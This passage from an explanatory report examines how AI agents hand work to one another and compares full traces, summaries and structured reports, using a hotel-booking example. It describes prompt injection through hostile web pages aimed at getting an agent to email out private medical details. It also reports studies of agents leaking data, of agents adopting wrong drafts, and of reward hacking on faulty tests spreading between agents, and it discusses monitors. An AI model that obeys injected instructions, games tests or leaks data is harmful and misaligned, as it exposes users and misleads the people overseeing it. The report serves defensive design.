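If the agents pass on full traces, the first handover probably tells the researcher about Marta's operation, which it doesn't need to know about. The researcher also reads untrusted pages, and a hostile page could contain a hidden instruction to open a web address containing Marta's details. The writer then receives both the private data and the hidden instruction, and it can send email. The writer could also notice the guess about the bedrooms, but only if it picks that line out of a long trace.

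If the researcher passes on only the final result, the writer doesn't learn about Marta's operation or the price limit. But the researcher's guess now looks like a fact, so the writer has no reason to ask about the bedrooms, and Marta may discover the problem when she arrives.

A structured report can avoid both problems if it has the right fields. For each requirement, the researcher would have to state what it found, link to the page and mark whether the page confirms it. Fixed fields also leave less room for hostile instructions, especially if ordinary software checks that the price is a number and that the email address belongs to the hotel's website. A hostile page could supply a false address, which would look like a normal result under all three rules.

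The form wouldn't help if the researcher misread the page and marked the bedrooms as confirmed. The link would at least let someone check.

Companies that use the main closed models can't choose the full-trace rule, because they receive a summary at most. Passing on that summary could be worse than passing on a report, since it might mention Marta's operation and leave out the guess.

### How current systems hand over work

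Claude Code can start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a job. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally begins with a fresh conversation. The main agent gives it a written task, but it doesn't see the main agent's conversation or system prompt. Only its final message goes back to the main agent, so a subagent that has searched dozens of files might return a single paragraph.

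This is mainly to save space. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results and logs. Privacy is a side benefit. However, unless the developer forbids it, Claude can also start a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. A fork of the planner would receive the manager's message about Marta's operation.

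Claude Code also scans a subagent's final message, before the main agent reads it, for imitations of its own instruction tags, mentions of permission settings, and lines that imitate the start of a new conversation turn. It disables the fake tags and turn markers, and adds a warning for tags and permission settings. It never removes or rewords anything. A request in ordinary English to email the planner's instructions to a rate-checking service would match none of these patterns, so it would reach the main agent unchanged.

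The company can see more than the main agent, because the software that runs the agents receives each subagent's internal messages, labelled with the call that started that subagent. The company can therefore log every page the researcher opened without showing them to the writer.

Agents from different companies need a common format, and the most established one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations now back it. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with other developers' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to join.

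The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, which means agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". An agent that delegates a task gets back the task's status, any outputs ("artifacts") and, optionally, a message history. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), notes that the other agent's memory and model also stay hidden.

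This makes sense between companies, since Tencent has no reason to show Huawei its agent's reasoning. But the principle only means that agents don't have to share their reasoning. Developers can still send it, and *rs-adk 0.5.0*, a software library for building agents, lets them label part of an A2A message as reasoning. Google's *a2a extension* for its agent toolkit fixes a fault that wrongly labelled other agents' outputs as "thoughts". An app that hides thoughts from its users might have hidden the answer as a result.

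A2A also doesn't limit what an agent writes in its outputs. They can be structured data or free text, so a company that wants fixed fields has to define them itself.

### Reasoning that disappears when the model changes

A company could try to preserve the reasoning by running all three agents in one conversation, so that each model receives the encrypted reasoning blocks from the models before it, but the protections against extracting reasoning make this difficult.

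The writer agent needs its own instructions and an email tool, but adding them partway through a conversation could make it fail Anthropic's conversation check. A company that didn't know about Anthropic's feature for changing tools might give the research agent the email tool from the start. That would be a mistake, because the agent reading hostile pages could then send email.

The choice of models matters too. Suppose the company solves the first problem, then uses its strongest model for planning and cheaper ones for the rest:

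| Agent | Model | Earlier reasoning the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Claude Fable 5.2 | None yet |
| Researcher | Claude Haiku 5.5 | None, because it can't read Fable 5.2's blocks |
| Writer | Claude Opus 5.5 | The researcher's, but not the planner's |

If the company used these models in the order Haiku, Opus, Fable, each could read the earlier models' reasoning, at least on Anthropic's own platform. A pipeline can therefore keep its reasoning when it moves up to stronger models, but loses it when a strong model plans and delegates to weaker ones. The company may not notice the loss, because Anthropic drops unreadable blocks without returning an error.

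OpenAI has similar rules. Reasoning carries over only within a model family, so GPT-5.5 can't use reasoning from GPT-5.6. Moving to a less capable model in the same family also loses it. But OpenAI's response can include a list of what it removed and why, so the company's software can raise an alarm.

A missing reasoning block is much harder to overlook with Google's Gemini 3 models. In the forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reports that an agent kept crashing because the software that saved its conversations had apparently removed the encrypted reasoning. The crashes were annoying, but they alerted the developer that something was missing.

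No provider can decrypt another's blocks. If the planner runs on Claude, the researcher on Gemini and the writer on GPT, each provider can read at most its own part, and the company has only summaries. If something goes wrong, nobody can read the reasoning behind the whole job. The best substitute is the handover reports, which are in plain text and cover every step. The company should save them all under one job number, with the name of the model that wrote each.

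### Does the next agent use the message well?

An agent can do worse with another agent's message than without it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave one agent a question and its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database. They compared its answers with and without a draft from another agent. The drafts included step-by-step reasoning and cited evidence, so they resembled a tidy reasoning trace.

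The tests covered 25 combinations of model and benchmark. The second agent could answer 2,667 questions correctly on its own, but got 297 of them (about 11%) wrong after reading the draft. In the worst combination the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 failures examined, the agent had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

The drafts also corrected many answers that the second agent would have got wrong. When it had its own evidence, the help and the harm nearly cancelled out. Without evidence, it gained much more from the draft, because it could barely answer otherwise. The writer in the hotel example has no evidence of its own, so it needs the researcher's findings and can't tell when one is false.

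Adding reasoning to a wrong answer may make it more persuasive. When Gong and colleagues changed only the conclusion of the first agent's draft, the second agent's answers shifted significantly in four of nine tests. The effect was stronger when they also changed the supporting reasoning. This weakens the case for passing on full traces, which depends on the next agent noticing flaws in the argument.

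Labelling the draft as unverified made no clear difference, and neither did telling the agent to prioritise its own evidence. Letting the agent answer before reading the draft didn't solve the problem either.

Removing a wrong draft helped, but removing a correct one reduced accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A company would therefore need a reliable way to identify bad drafts. On one benchmark, removing flagged drafts was worthwhile only if at least 66% of them were wrong, and on another the threshold was 94%.

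The main model in these tests was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. But the problem appeared in all five models that received drafts, including the newer Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong drafts, but their wrong drafts could still override correct answers. Longer pipelines may make this worse. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors became more likely to spread as the number of agents grew.

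### Short messages can leak private data too

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe an agent that scheduled medical appointments. It sent the patient a clean confirmation, which would have passed any check of the final output. But its earlier message asking another agent to verify something had contained the patient's complete medical record.

To find out how common this is, the researchers ran teams of agents, each with one agent coordinating the others, through 1,000 invented scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. They counted a leak whenever private information appeared somewhere the task didn't require it.

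| Where they looked | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a team | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents in a team | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by a team | 46.7% |

Splitting the work between agents made the final output more private, perhaps because fewer details reached the agent that wrote it. But in about 42% of the team runs, private data leaked within the team and not in the final output, so a company that checked only the final email would have missed those leaks.

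The definition is strict because it counts a detail as leaked even if it never left the company's own systems. Such a leak can still do harm if the receiving agent talks to outsiders or someone breaks into the logs. The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old and didn't write reasoning traces, so the agents leaked all this in ordinary messages. Reasoning models often repeat private details in their traces even when told not to, so passing on full traces would probably leak more.

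A short message protects private information only if someone has decided what belongs in it. In the hotel example, the planner's form would have a field for access needs but not for the reason behind them.

### A cheat that spread through finished work

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that never see each other's reasoning. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by writing code specially to pass the faulty test.

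In the team experiments, each agent could open a file that listed the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled each submission as accepted or rejected, and the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In the main team experiment, the file contained nothing else about the teammates' work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

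The contrast with the 7% overstates how much the teammate's cheat mattered, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Mostly because of that sentence, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. The effect of seeing a cheat was still very large in a more controlled experiment with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, where showing agents one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

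The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also varied between models. One such example raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These results weaken the case for passing on only final results, because the agents saw only finished code and a label. The code showed them how to cheat, and the label suggested that cheating was acceptable. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they cheated because it seemed acceptable. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause, so this isn't proof, but changing only the label did change how often they cheated.

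Two further experiments suggest that short handovers still help. Agents first worked on a problem where they could see an accepted cheat, then moved to a new problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it hadn't. The notes therefore spread much less cheating than the full conversation did. Vaid didn't test handing over a reasoning trace, so it's unclear how much cheating that would spread.

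Rejecting a cheat wasn't enough to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat worked better if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it.

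### Showing reasoning to a peer and to a monitor

A peer agent reads a trace to continue the work, so anything in the trace can end up in its answer or actions. A monitor reads the same trace to judge it, and the company can limit the monitor's response to an alert or a pause. If the travel site's hidden instruction reaches the writer, the writer could follow it using its email tool, which the monitor doesn't have. A monitoring model can still be swayed by what it reads, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

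The writer and the monitor also need different parts of the trace. The writer needs the hotel's name, price and address, while the monitor needs what the report leaves out, such as the hidden instruction and the guess about the bedrooms. The monitor could compare the researcher's trace with its report and notice that "probably" in the trace became "confirmed" in the report. The writer could make the same comparison only by reading all the risky material itself.

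A peer may be a better checker because it is already working on the task and may understand it better. But the agents in Gong and colleagues' study often copied a wrong draft even when they had the evidence to reject it. They did best when told exactly where the mistake was. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. A monitor that finds a mistake should therefore send the writer a specific correction, such as "The hotel's website doesn't confirm step-free bedrooms, so ask", without sharing the trace.

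If the monitor rejects a piece of work, the company should also move it to a log that only investigators can open, so that other agents can't read it. In Vaid's experiment, the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, where agents could copy them. Nobody has yet tested whether removing them stops the spread, but the company loses little by doing so.

The monitor should check every handover before the next agent acts on it. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) argues that failures in multi-agent systems often develop gradually as agents communicate, so a check of the final answer may come too late. In the hotel example, a check before the writer starts could stop both the leak of Marta's medical details and the email to the attacker.

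The company can give its monitor all three full traces if the models are open-weight. With closed models, the monitor has to rely on the handover reports, tool calls and summaries, and the provider may not know that the three conversations belong to one job. If the researcher agent belongs to another company and connects through A2A, the hotel customer's monitor can check only what that agent sends back.
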